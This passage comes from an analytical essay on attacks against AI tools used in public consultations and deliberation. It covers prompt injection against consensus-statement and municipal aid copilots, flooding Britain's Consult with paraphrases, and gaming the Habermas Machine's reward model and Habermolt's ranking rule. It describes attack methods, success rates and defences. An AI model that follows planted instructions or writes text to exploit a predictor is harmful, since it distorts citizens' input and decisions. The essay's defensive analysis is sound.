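That repair also changes what the consensus statement means. If three people out of five support a proposal, the model is trained to write a statement in favour. Polis and Community Notes look for agreement across opposed groups to avoid treating a narrow majority as consensus. Counting opinions also brings back the problem of fake accounts. If a group opposes a proposal by three to two, two sockpuppets with ordinary opinions can turn the result into four to three in favour, and their submissions contain no injected instructions for a detector to flag.

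Other defences leave the participants' original words intact but protect the result less well. One trains the model on pairs of good and corrupted statements to prefer the good ones, then applies reinforcement learning. Attacks still succeeded up to 23% of the time for some parties and 44% in some policy areas. Another, called deliberative alignment, trains the model on written reasoning about the rules. The highest attack success rates against it were 21.1% for parties and 34.4% for policy areas. In the thesis, two recent methods from computer security reduced misalignment only to 46–47%, about the same as the detector alone. Giving the model a calculator for the count reduced it to 29.6%.

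### The price honest participants pay

The detector wrongly flagged none of the genuine opinions the team tested it on, but there were only 753 of them. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, like the British review of the water sector, that would mean up to 200 people losing their say.

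The real rate could be higher, because these opinions came from paid or invited participants answering simple questions, not from angry residents or lobbyists. The detector's instructions permit strong political language only if it doesn't demonise other views. Deciding whether it does is a political judgement that has little to do with whether the submission contains an instruction for the model.

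Automatic deletion also gives attackers a new way to silence people. If somebody slipped a suspicious sentence into a campaign's shared letter, the detector could throw out thousands of sincere submissions. Setting flagged texts aside for a person to read would prevent this, and would let the organiser keep the genuine opinion in a submission that also contains an instruction.

The detector missed about 0.7% of the planted texts. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 different versions would have about an even chance of getting at least one past it. The detector might miss more attacks written by outsiders, because the team wrote both the test attacks and the detector's instructions. Researchers have shown that attackers who adapt to published defences can beat them.

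Reducing opinions to a stance and some bullet points can distort them in less visible ways. A participant who supports a new road only if it has a bus lane may be recorded as supporting the road unconditionally. The model that lists the reasons can also invent a reason or slant a real one, and the participant would normally never find out. Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge these risks but leave measuring them to future research.

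When there was no attack, the complete defence changed the direction of a statement 1.2–3.7% of the time according to the January version, but about 15% of the time according to the thesis. The higher rate would be hard to accept where attacks are rare. If one group in a hundred contained an attack, a defence with that rate would alter far more honest results than it could protect from attack.

### False facts instead of commands

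A study of a different public service found the same kind of trade-off, as well as one attack that the defences barely affected. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built an assistant that reads applications for municipal aid, summarises each file, checks the requirements and suggests where to send it. A human official then decides. The rules came from three real aid schemes, but the team never put the assistant into service.

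The team tested attacks with six aims, such as sending a file to the wrong department, inserting false payment details and falsifying the summary. They tried each aim with five ways of placing the text and five styles of attack, on four light commercial models, both without defences and with four defensive set-ups, for a total of 3,000 tests. Every test kept the original application intact, which avoids the main flaw in the deliberation study. An attack counted as a success only if it produced the deviation the attacker wanted, as judged by an automatic check and, in less obvious cases, a language model.

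Without defences, 15.8% of attacks succeeded. This rate isn't directly comparable with those for consensus statements, because the tasks and measures differ. Across all conditions, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the most robust model and 15.1% against the weakest. An organiser can therefore reduce the risk considerably by testing several models before choosing one.

Hidden text was the least effective way to plant instructions, succeeding 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for text the applicant typed openly into the form. An organiser who searches only for white text on a white page would miss the more effective attacks. Hidden text is still worth looking for, because an honest participant has little reason to use it. Software can detect it by comparing the words it extracts from a file with the words visible on the page.

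The defences reduced attack success as follows:

- Placing markers throughout the applicant's text, to remind the model that it is untrusted, brought the rate down to 11.5%.
- Putting the applicant's text in a clearly separated block, and telling the model which instructions take priority, brought it down to 10.8%.
- Screening the text with a simple filter before the model read it brought it down to 5.3%.
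- Using all three together brought it down to 2.3%.

The combined defence makes the assistant less accurate on honest applications, though it looks best on other measures. Without defences, the assistant got everything right in 80.5% of honest applications. With markers in the text, alone or as part of the combination, this fell to 59.0%, apparently because the markers made the text harder for the models to read. The filter alone caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

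Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 contain an attack. At these rates, the combined defence would stop about 13 or 14 more attacks than no defence, but would introduce errors into more than 2,000 additional honest applications. The filter would stop about 10 attacks without introducing any errors. The combined defence makes sense only if a successful attack is enormously more harmful than an ordinary mistake, or if attacks are very common.

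The average also combines very different results for different types of attack. The filter cut misrouting from 38% to 2%, because a command to send a file elsewhere looks out of place in an application. Falsified summaries stayed at 8%, because these attacks contained no command to detect. The applicant typically put a false but plausible number in an attachment, such as a lower income than the one on the official form, and the model copied it into the summary. Of the 14 attacks that got past the combined defence, 12 falsified either the summary or the list of requirements.

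Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that the defences fail here because they don't check where a fact in the summary came from. They are right to present this as a hypothesis. Only 8 of 100 attempts to falsify the summary worked without defences, and the model that judged the results tended to overcount these successes. Some of these attacks are also hard to tell apart from ordinary lying on a form.

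This problem is harder to fix in a consultation. A city can compare an applicant's claimed income with the official form, but there is no official record of what a resident thinks about a new road. The organiser can still require the summary to cite the submissions behind every claim. A reader could then see whether a statement that local businesses oppose the road came from 200 shopkeepers or from one person who claimed to speak for them.

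### Limiting what one submission can reach

All the defences so far are meant to stop the model from following a planted instruction. An organiser can also design the process so that an instruction does less damage if the model follows it.

One way to limit the effect of planted instructions is to have the model label each submission separately and let ordinary software count the labels. A planted instruction can then change the label on its own submission, but the model never reads it alongside other submissions. This works well for counting how many people support something or mention a theme. It works less well for writing a consensus statement, because a person or a model eventually has to combine the reasons people give.

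Gudiño and colleagues propose a similar idea for consensus statements, in which small groups write local statements and a model merges them step by step. With 1,000 participants in groups of five, an instruction from one person would at first reach only one of the 200 local statements. It could reach the merged statements if the local statement repeated it, and someone with accounts in many groups could plant it in each of them. The team has not tested this design.

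They also suggest letting participants choose among summaries of the earlier opinions before the model writes the final statement. People would probably notice if a summary suddenly changed the subject, but they would be less likely to notice that a minority's argument was missing unless they belonged to that minority. Showing each group the summary of its own opinions would let the people most likely to spot such an omission check for it.

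The organiser can also test for planted instructions without a detector, and with less effort, by dividing the submissions at random into ten batches, summarising each one separately, and comparing the results. One planted instruction can directly affect only one batch, so a summary that differs sharply from the other nine is worth checking. Honest differences between batches will cause some false alarms, especially when opinion is evenly split, but checking them takes only some reading time and excludes no one's submission.

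Human review is the usual last defence, but its effectiveness depends on what the reviewer reads. The official in the municipal study would see the assistant's summary first, and a falsified summary looks just like an accurate one. Reviewers under time pressure may accept it without opening the file, although Cisneros-González and colleagues caution that public officials in experiments don't always defer to software. If reviewers read a random sample of the original submissions before seeing the summary, they would have an independent impression to compare it with.

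## Can repeated or tailored text distort a summary without giving it instructions?

Repeated text can distort the numbers in a summary even when the software labels every submission correctly. Three hundred rewordings of one opinion look like three hundred people who hold it, and they contain no instructions for a detector to find. Repetition might also push other people's arguments out of the summary, but this is less certain. Researchers have measured several biases that might contribute to this effect, but nobody appears to have tested large numbers of paraphrases on a working consultation tool.

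### Where a flood enters Consult

Consult, the British tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review, builds a list of themes for each question and counts the responses that mention each theme. It doesn't write a single summary of all the responses. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, described the process in a transparency record in May 2025, when the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

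Consult first labels each response individually as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. One submission therefore shouldn't change another's label, although it is unclear from DSIT's general description of the software whether several responses can share a prompt. Each paraphrased submission still adds one to the total for its side. DSIT suggests that analysts use these totals for an early view of how many people agreed.

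Next, the model reads responses in batches and lists the themes it finds in each batch, so one person's response can now affect how the model describes the others. Consult groups responses by stance before batching them, which gives some protection because a flood of objections is mostly batched with other objections and has little effect on the supporters' themes. A campaign could get around this by submitting texts that claim to support the proposal before raising the objection.

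A flood of similar comments can make rare points on the same side easier to miss. Suppose 500 real opponents fill ten batches of 50, five of them raise the same unusual point, and the model lists a point only if at least two responses in a batch mention it. The unusual point has a 69% chance of being listed. If a campaign adds 500 paraphrases of another argument, mixed in at random, the chance falls to 41%. The batch size and the two-mention rule are invented, so the example shows only how dilution could work.

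Consult then merges similar themes from all the batches into a shorter list. This undoes much of the flood's effect on the list, since a complaint that turns up in every batch still becomes one theme. But a rare point can disappear into a broader one. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures where reviewers had to split a theme about all protected characteristics into one for each characteristic. A further step rewords the themes in neutral language. This step works on the list, not the submissions, so repetition has no direct effect on it, and a campaign will struggle to get its slogan into the result.

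In the last automated step, the model assigns each response to zero or more themes. A flood of paraphrases has its full effect here, because each one adds one to the theme's count. A single long submission can add to a dozen counts, but only once to each. DSIT reports that the themes are robust to differences in spelling and grammar, which helps with honest responses but also helps group reworded copies under the same theme.

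If a theme is missing from the list by this point, Consult rarely recovers it. In the Scottish consultation, the model could label a response "Other" when no theme fitted. It did so 47 times, while the human reviewers did so 793 times. When the reviewers went back to these responses, they often found the missing theme on the longer list from before themes were merged.

Officials check the work when they edit the theme list and again when they review the labels. The Scottish reviewers first saw three example responses per theme, and later ten after they asked for more. They couldn't have told from so few examples that 300 responses resembled each other. Reviewing labels doesn't help much either, because the labels on paraphrases are correct, as when a reworded complaint about cost is labeled "cost". Six reviewers divided the Scottish responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each. With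 the work split this way, each reviewer would have seen only about 50 of the 300 paraphrases, scattered among other responses.

DSIT's record covers the risks of biased models, opaque reasoning, misunderstood jargon, and legal doubts about whether officials would still properly read and consider every response, but not flooding or prompt injection. DSIT mentions careful review of the data at input, but elsewhere describes the only pre-processing as getting the data into the right format, so apparently nothing removes duplicates. The record's update history shows no updates since its publication on 14 May 2025, although the tool has changed since then. An evaluation from August 2025 does not test resistance to manipulation either.

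### What the evaluations measured

Makinson and colleagues compared Consult's themes for each response with the themes that a reviewer settled on. They used an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of Consult's labels that were right) with recall (the share of the right labels that Consult found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The score averaged 0.76 across all responses, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

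The August evaluation, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator, the government team that built Consult, found an agreement score of 0.816 between the tool and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. It concluded that Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. However, the reviewers were editing labels that Consult had supplied. Two people who independently edit the same draft will usually each stay closer to the draft than to the other's version, so the design of the comparison favours Consult.

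Neither score measures resistance to flooding. If Consult scored 0.76 on 1,000 genuine responses and labelled 300 simple paraphrases perfectly, its average would rise to about 0.82.

Makinson and colleagues argue that small counting errors matter little because policy recommendations depend mainly on the order of the themes. In their example question, Consult put theme A ahead of theme B by 318 to 277, while the reviewers put B ahead by 329 to 250. By the reviewers' count, adding 80 paraphrases of a comment expressing theme A would put A ahead. For comparison, CiviClick delivered more than 20,000 emails to the Los Angeles air district.

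The benefits consultation also attracted a campaign through an outside website, which asked three free-text questions about disability payments. The Incubator evaluated these responses separately from the main ones. In the first round, agreement between two reviewers was only 0.48, and Consult scored slightly lower against each of them. In the second round, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator calls the results encouraging but does not explain the increase. Separating the responses was good practice, but it was possible because the campaign used its own website. Paraphrases sent through the ordinary form would have been counted with the main responses.

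### Twelve per cent or thirty-two?

Suppose 1,000 people answer a consultation, and 120 of them (12%) say that the plan would hurt small shops. A campaign then submits 300 paraphrases of that point, so it now appears in 420 of 1,300 responses, or 32%. Another concern falls from 20% to 15%, although the same 200 people still hold it. If the organiser counts the campaign as one response, the point about small shops appears in 121 of 1,001 responses, which is again 12%.

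This correction is right if one person or company produced the 300 texts. But if 300 shopkeepers each asked a chatbot to polish the same point, 32% is the true share of respondents who made it, and the correction drops 299 of them from the count. The texts might look the same in both cases.

Exact matching rarely makes this mistake with independently written responses, but it misses nearly all paraphrases because a single changed word stops two texts from matching. Software that searches for shared phrases can catch the crude word-swapping of the 2017 net neutrality comments, but a language model can rewrite every sentence. To catch that, the organiser has to compare meanings. Usually, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the organiser chooses how close two embeddings must be for the software to treat the texts as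 copies.

No cut-off can separate copying from agreement, because people who agree also write texts with similar meanings. Short answers are the hardest to separate. The Scottish responses that reviewers finished in under five seconds averaged 12 words, and there are few ways to say in 12 words that something costs too much. If a cut-off catches 90% of the 300 paraphrases but also merges half of the 120 genuine responses, the concern about small shops falls to about 9%, below its true share. Opponents could exploit this by sending clumsy copies of the shopkeepers' argument, so that the filter removes genuine responses along with the copies.

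### Biases that a campaign could exploit

Summarising models treat common and uncommon opinions differently, so repeating an argument could affect a prose summary even if it contains no counts or percentages. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on Americans' opinions about ten questions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of these questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

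Opinions from self-described minorities scored lower with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions that were unusual in content, and these scored about 0.04 lower on average across all ten questions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of about 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the result.

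The scoring model is a weaker part of the study, because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgements and it may itself have trouble recognising an unusual opinion in a summary. Even if the bias is real, the study didn't test whether a flood of fake opinions could turn an ordinary view into a minority one and make the summary cover it less well, though both effects are plausible.

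The order of submissions can also affect a summary. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They then had another model reconstruct each speaker's argument from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate least accurately. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, two small open models favoured late ones, and GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to this bias.

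If an organiser feeds submissions to a model in order of arrival, a campaign could time its messages to land in a favourable position. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of position in the two models it checked, with up to 1,000 short comments. Position may matter less for short comments than for speeches because, when the model skips one comment out of 1,000, somebody else has probably made the same point. If it skips a named speaker's speech, that speaker's argument is lost. The organiser can easily remove any advantage from timing by shuffling the submissions.

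Models also disagree about a comment's main point. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. On 150 comments labelled by humans, the models correctly identified support or opposition about 93–96% of the time. But when the models named the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, even after the researchers grouped similar labels. For one comment from a convenience store worker, one model named the burden on small stores and another named wasted stock. Given 17 categories from human experts, all four agreed on 29.9% of the comments.

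A campaign could exploit this by tailoring its texts to one model. Consult's code is public and DSIT has named the model, so anyone can run drafts through a similar set-up and keep the ones that produce the theme they want. Because models disagree, an organiser could also choose the one whose list of themes it likes best. But Najera and colleagues studied honest comments and did not measure how much either tactic could achieve.

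The closest test of deliberate flooding is a 2026 simulation, *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*. It modelled a vote in which 1,000 people each saw up to 20 arguments per side, ranked by endorsements. An argument could also rise in the ranking if its author linked it to a popular one. Attackers each wrote an argument that made the same two points and linked it to the most popular arguments on both sides. Arguments repeating these two points then filled the lists.

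Without an attack, the lists covered about 81% of the distinct points people had raised. Coverage fell to 65% with 5% attackers and to 34% with 25%. The attack needed no sockpuppets. When the simulator gave more weight to links that more people had made, coverage with 25% attackers was 46% instead of 34%.

This attack worked on a recommender, a system that chooses which arguments to show people, and depended on links that most consultations don't have. Consult would also merge the attackers' two points into one or two themes before making its final list, so copies shouldn't take up many places. The result is more relevant to platforms that display a limited number of top submissions without combining similar ones.

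### Defences that leave the submissions in

An organiser can describe each distinct argument once, with the best evidence for it, and report the counts separately. In the example above, it would report that 420 submissions mentioned small shops and that 300 of them closely resembled each other. Readers could then see both the 32% and the 12%, and the organiser wouldn't have to decide whether the 300 were real. Officials would lose their simple ranking of what the public cares about, but an open consultation is a poor source for one anyway, because people choose whether to respond.

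Organisers can also trace claims back to submissions, as they would to catch false facts. Consult already stores which responses belong to each theme, and its dashboard lets officials read the originals. For a prose summary, organisers could adapt Cunningham and colleagues' method and check whether the points in a random sample of submissions can be recovered from the summary. Human annotators judged 96% of their model's extractions accurate. But that study used parliamentary speeches, whose speakers are named, and with anonymous submissions it is harder to tell whose point the summary has kept. Tracing helps against a flood of similar submissions only if somebody opens the sources and notices the resemblance. Otherwise, a sentence with 420 sources looks better supported than one with 120.

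As with an opinion map, the organiser can rerun the analysis without a suspicious cluster. The rerun should start with the search for themes, because subtracting 300 from a count would not bring back a theme that the flood had diluted. Models can produce different themes from the same responses when the prompt is reworded, and sometimes even when nothing changes. The organiser should therefore also rerun the analysis on the full set, and again with a random 300 responses removed, to see how much the result varies for reasons other than the suspicious cluster. No published study seems to have tried this on a consultation.

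Najera and colleagues suggest comparing several models and sending the comments they disagree about to human readers. This should help against text tailored to a single model's habits. Their test also suggests that people notice things the models miss. In a sample of 40 comments, the human annotator's revised labels included nine ideas that none of the four models had first proposed. But the method could steer readers away from a flood of simple, clearly worded paraphrases, because models are likely to agree on them. Reviewers would then spend their time on complicated honest comments and never see the copies. An organiser who compares models therefore still has to read some submissions at random.

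Shuffling the input and summarising it in stages can reduce the effect of order. Cunningham and colleagues had the models summarise each speech separately, combine all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then write the final summary. This reduced the order bias in all five models, although three of them represented the earliest speakers somewhat less accurately. The Claude models still put speakers of languages other than English at a disadvantage.

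### Why US law looks to substance

American federal agencies have a legal reason to care less about the number of comments they receive. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to invite comments on most proposed rules, consider the relevant material they receive, and explain the basis of the final rule. A court reviewing the rule asks whether the agency addressed the significant points raised in the comments. The procedure exists to give the agency facts and arguments it may have missed. It isn't a vote, and the people who comment are not a representative sample of the public.

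Under this standard, 300 paraphrases of a weak objection carry no more legal weight than one, and the agency can answer them together. A single comment with good evidence may require a detailed reply. Merging similar arguments is therefore less risky here than in a process that reports percentages, as long as the agency keeps any new evidence in individual comments.

The law gives less protection to that single comment if officials never see it. A model that covers unusual opinions poorly might leave it out of the summary, and a flood of other comments could make this more likely. The agency would still be responsible for the omission, and a court could send the rule back. The law also doesn't stop somebody from flooding an agency with substantive comments. A language model could write 300 technical objections, some citing invented studies, and officials would have to work out which ones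 deserve an answer. Removing duplicates would not help, because each objection would be different.

These rules also don't apply to every process that collects public input. A company that asks people how its AI model should behave has no duty under the Act to answer the best argument it receives, and can rank submissions by volume.

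## Can participants exploit a model that predicts what they will endorse?

In theory, participants can exploit such a model, but there appears to be no published experiment in which they tried. An organiser can have a model predict which joint statement people would support, instead of ranking submissions by volume. Participants then affect the result partly through the model's predictions about them, so they may gain by writing something other than what they think.

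### An election in which nobody votes

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes tests of the system on British participants, usually in groups of five. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the opinions averaged 65 words.

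*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine then simulated an election. One language model drafted many possible group statements, for example 32. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft, which gave a predicted ranking for every participant. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, combined these rankings.

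Participants took part only after the simulated election. According to Revel and Pénigaud, they ranked its top four drafts, and the Schulze method picked a winner from their real rankings. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine wrote new drafts with the critiques as added input, and the participants ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

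The experiments had 5,734 participants in total and used two versions of Chinchilla, a model the researchers now call dated. In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were nonprofessional participants who had some training and were promised a bonus. In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. The gap in size between a group's majority and minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, so groups ended up more united. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

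These results come from people who had little reason to lie, because no policy depended on what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues say the machine is safe to use only if participants act in good faith. In their 2026 paper, they state that it assumes sincere input and call for red teaming, which means hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also report that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' high ratings than any other part of the machine, so a participant who misleads the reward model interferes with the machine's most important part.

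### Why some lies pay under almost any voting rule

A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can get a better result by misreporting what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that hardly any voting rule meets this standard. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, give the usual conditions: the rule always names one winner without using chance, voters may submit any ranking of the options, at least three options can win, and no single voter can dictate the result. Under every such rule, at least one set of rankings lets a voter do better by lying.

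Suppose nine people discuss the voting age, and the machine produces three drafts. Draft A would let 16-year-olds vote in local elections only, draft B would let them vote in all elections, and draft C would leave the age at 18. Three people rank the drafts A, B, C; four rank them B, A, C; and two rank them C, A, B. Draft A wins under the Schulze method because it beats each of the others head-to-head, B by five to four and C by seven to two.

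Now suppose the four supporters of B claim that their ranking is B, C, A.

| Contest | Honest rankings | After the four misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 5–4 | A wins 5–4 |
| A against C | A wins 7–2 | C wins 6–3 |
| B against C | B wins 7–2 | B wins 7–2 |

The results now form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. B's chain to A runs through C, with victories of 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. A's direct victory over B has a strength of only 5, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because B's direct victory over C has a strength of 7 and C's chain to B through A has a strength of 5. B therefore wins, and the four voters who lied get their first choice instead of their second.

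All four have to lie for B to win outright. If only two lie, A still wins, and if three do, A and B tie. But the theorem concerns a single voter. Suppose three of the four really prefer C to A, and only the fourth is tempted to lie. A and B then tie if everyone votes honestly. If the tie-break favours A, the fourth person can elect B without help by moving A to last place.

The lie can also backfire. If A's three supporters expect it and retaliate by reporting A, C, B, then C beats A 6–3 and B 5–4. The voting age stays at 18, which is the last choice of seven of the nine people in their true rankings.

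The theorem proves that such opportunities exist but doesn't show how often they arise or how easily a voter could spot one. Some evidence comes from a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, summarised by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues. The study trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically with limited information, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, was comparatively hard.

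Participants could also ask a chatbot for tactical advice. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark of 600 small elections to test whether language models, given everyone else's ballots, can find a dishonest ballot that gets a voter a better result. They have published the design and its baselines, but no results for language models, and the five voting rules in the benchmark don't include Schulze.

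### The lie has to survive translation

Participants in the Habermas Machine's simulated election submit prose, so the four supporters of B can't hand in a false ranking. They have to write opinions that lead the reward model to predict the ranking B, C, A. For example, they might claim that a vote in local elections alone would be worse than no change. Some people sincerely hold such all-or-nothing views, so the text would not look suspicious.

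The reward model might still rank A second, since most people who want votes at 16 would presumably accept half of what they want. The four also have to write their opinions before seeing any drafts or what the others wrote. The drafting model uses the same false opinions, so it might never write draft A, which would suit the liars, or it might write a new compromise that they like even less.

It is therefore unclear whether the theorem applies to this stage. The theorem assumes that voters can submit any ranking, but here they can submit only rankings that some text would lead the model to predict. The drafting model also samples its wording, so the outcome depends partly on chance. No one seems to have measured how reliably people can steer their own predicted rankings, and that measurement would be a better guide to the real risk than the theorem is.

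Practice would probably help participants exploit the model. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that people may learn to manipulate the machine by using it repeatedly, even if they don't understand it in detail. The researchers have also published the questions and data from their experiments, which an attacker could use to train an imitation of the reward model and rehearse on it. A group that meets regularly, such as a residents' association, would find manipulation easier than strangers who meet once, because its members can guess one another's opinions.

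### Extreme opinions and strategic critiques

Exaggerating an opinion is simpler than faking a particular ranking, and it requires no knowledge of the other participants. Ovadya and colleagues assess the Habermas Machine as an example in their framework for grading democratic processes. They call its robustness "not fully tested" and suspect that someone who states a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others do. They also consider it open to coordinated, biased input. No experiment backs this judgement about the design, but Michiel Bakker, one of the two first authors of the 2024 study, is also an author of the assessment.

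The voting stage gives some protection against exaggeration, because nobody can rank a draft higher than first or lower than last. An earlier version of the machine combined scores for how strongly people liked each draft, which could reward people who overstate their feelings, according to the 2026 paper. But the drafting model reads participants' opinions, and ranking does not limit exaggeration there.

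Participants might be able to shift a group statement by exaggerating their views. In the 2024 study, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, and found that the first group statements gave minority opinions a weight equal to the minority's share of the group, 29% on average. In a group of five with four people at +1 and one at −1, weights of 80% and 20% would put the statement at 0.6. If the dissenter wrote as though they were at −3, the statement would move to 0.2.

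This calculation applies a pattern found in sincere opinions to an insincere one, so it may not hold. The predicted votes of the other four should also count against any draft that moves too far from their views. The dissenter would gain mainly when several drafts appeal to the majority about equally, because the exaggeration could then shift all of those drafts.

Critiques give participants a second chance to influence the statement. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that critiques may limit attacks, since other participants can object to a skewed statement. But the revised statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 36%, above the minority's true share. Tessler and colleagues explain this as a correction that occurs when the minority objects to a first draft that appeals to the majority. A strategic participant could exploit this by posing as a member of an unhappy minority. Whether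 critiques reduce or increase manipulation overall depends on who writes the more persuasive ones, which is also untested.

Efforts to make such systems fairer can increase the reward for exaggeration. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) build a statement piece by piece, looking for the version that is best for whoever likes it least. By their measure, this method served the least satisfied participant better than the Habermas Machine did.

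Suppose four people would give one draft 8 out of 10 and another 5, while a fifth person would give them 6 and 7. If the winner is the draft with the higher minimum score, the first draft wins because its lowest score is 6 and the second's is 5. But if the fifth person's text makes the model predict a 3 for the first draft, the second draft wins. In a straight vote, the fifth person would lose 4–1 whatever they wrote. Any rule that protects the least satisfied person has this weakness, because the result depends on identifying that person.

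### Writing a statement for the predictor

An attacker can write a candidate statement that scores well with the predictor but would not appeal to people. The attacker can do this while stating their own opinion honestly, because the attack exploits prediction errors, which every predictor makes.

Even without an attacker, choosing the draft with the highest predicted appeal favours drafts the model overrates. Suppose a draft's predicted appeal is its true appeal plus an error, and that both vary equally from draft to draft. The top-rated of 32 drafts will then look about 2.9 units better than average, where one unit is the typical variation in true appeal, but half of that apparent advantage will be error. An attacker who privately tried 1,000 versions on a copy of the predictor could raise the error's contribution from about 1.5 units to 2.3. These figures only illustrate the mechanism,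 because the Habermas Machine combines rankings rather than scores.

The Schulze method offers some protection against copies because it is independent of clones, meaning that near-identical candidates don't split the vote and adding more of them doesn't help their side. This holds only if every voter ranks the copies next to each other. A predictor might rank two almost identical texts far apart because of one word. Submitting twenty versions of a statement would then give its author more chances of a favourable mistake.

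In the original Habermas Machine, only the drafting model can propose statements, so participants cannot carry out this attack directly. They can on *Habermolt*, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent can read all the opinions in a deliberation, add a candidate statement, and rank the candidates. The Schulze method then picks the winner. Users can connect agents they run themselves, with any model and any instructions, so an attacker could instruct an agent to write whatever the other agents will rank highest.

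Using a variety of agents might make exploitation harder, because a text that exploits one model may not work on another. But *Habermolt* found that opinions from outside agents were about as similar to one another as those from the platform's own agents, with average similarity scores of 0.747 and 0.745. If different models also rank statements similarly, which the study did not test, a statement that exploits one of them could work on many.

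*Habermolt* also has a rule that could let a statement win before any other agent has read it. When someone adds a statement, the platform inserts it at the median position in every existing agent's ranking. If agents honestly represent the nine people from the voting-age example and someone adds draft D, the platform puts D second, the middle of three places, in all nine rankings, just below each person's favourite. D then beats A 6–3, B 5–4 and C 7–2, and becomes the consensus statement whatever it contains.

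This follows from a literal reading of the rule, and there is no report of anyone exploiting it. The tactic works here because no draft is a majority's first choice. Agents can also move D down when they next review the deliberation. But the platform recalculates the winner after every change, so a well-timed addition could be in first place when somebody copies the result.

The *Habermolt* team worried that agents would write to win rather than to represent their users. It compared the platform's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. The judges compared the platform's winning statement with one that a single model had written from all the opinions, and chose which better suited each agent's opinion and profile. The platform's statement won 62% of the clear verdicts with one judge and 93% with the other.

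So the feared distortion did not show up in ordinary use, but this is weak evidence about attacks because the comparison did not include agents told to manipulate the outcome. The judges were also language models, and a statement that wins by appealing to language models might well appeal to them too.

### Asking people to vote on the finalists

The most direct defence against manipulated predictions is to have participants vote on the leading statements. A statement that the model rates highly but participants dislike should lose. The Habermas Machine already includes a vote in every round, and an organiser who dropped it to save time would lose the main check on the predictions. Ranking four statements takes each participant about as long in a group of 5,000 as in a group of five, so organisers don't need to drop the vote for large groups.

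Human votes do little to stop people who misstate their opinions, because they can lie again when they rank the finalists. Lying is even easier at that stage, since they can see the options and submit a false ranking directly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies in full because there are four finalists and participants can rank them in any order.

A final choice between two statements is safer. With two options and a simple majority, voting against one's favourite can only hurt it, which is why the theorem requires at least three. The Habermas Machine ends with a choice of this kind, between the first winner and the revised one. But earlier lies can determine which two statements reach the final choice. In the voting-age example, the false rankings put B first, C second and A last. If everyone then voted honestly in a run-off between the top two, B would beat C 7–2, even though A would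 have beaten B had it not been eliminated.

The example also suggests that a vote limits the damage, since seven of the nine people honestly prefer B to leaving the voting age alone. To pass a real vote, a manipulated statement has to be one that many participants can accept, even if they would have preferred another. Publishing such a statement does much less harm than publishing a consensus that hardly anybody supports.

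Participants have to actually vote, though. *Habermolt* lets users correct their agents at any time and sends them a weekly email about something their agent did. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. An organiser can't treat the silence of the other 83 as approval. In a real ratification, the organiser would show participants the final text and report how many voted for it.

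### Checking the predictions

The organiser can also use the vote on the finalists to test the reward model. Four statements form six pairs, and the organiser can count how many of a person's six preferences the model predicted correctly. Guessing would get three right on average. If the errors consistently favour one side of the debate, the simulated election probably excluded some of the other side's drafts.

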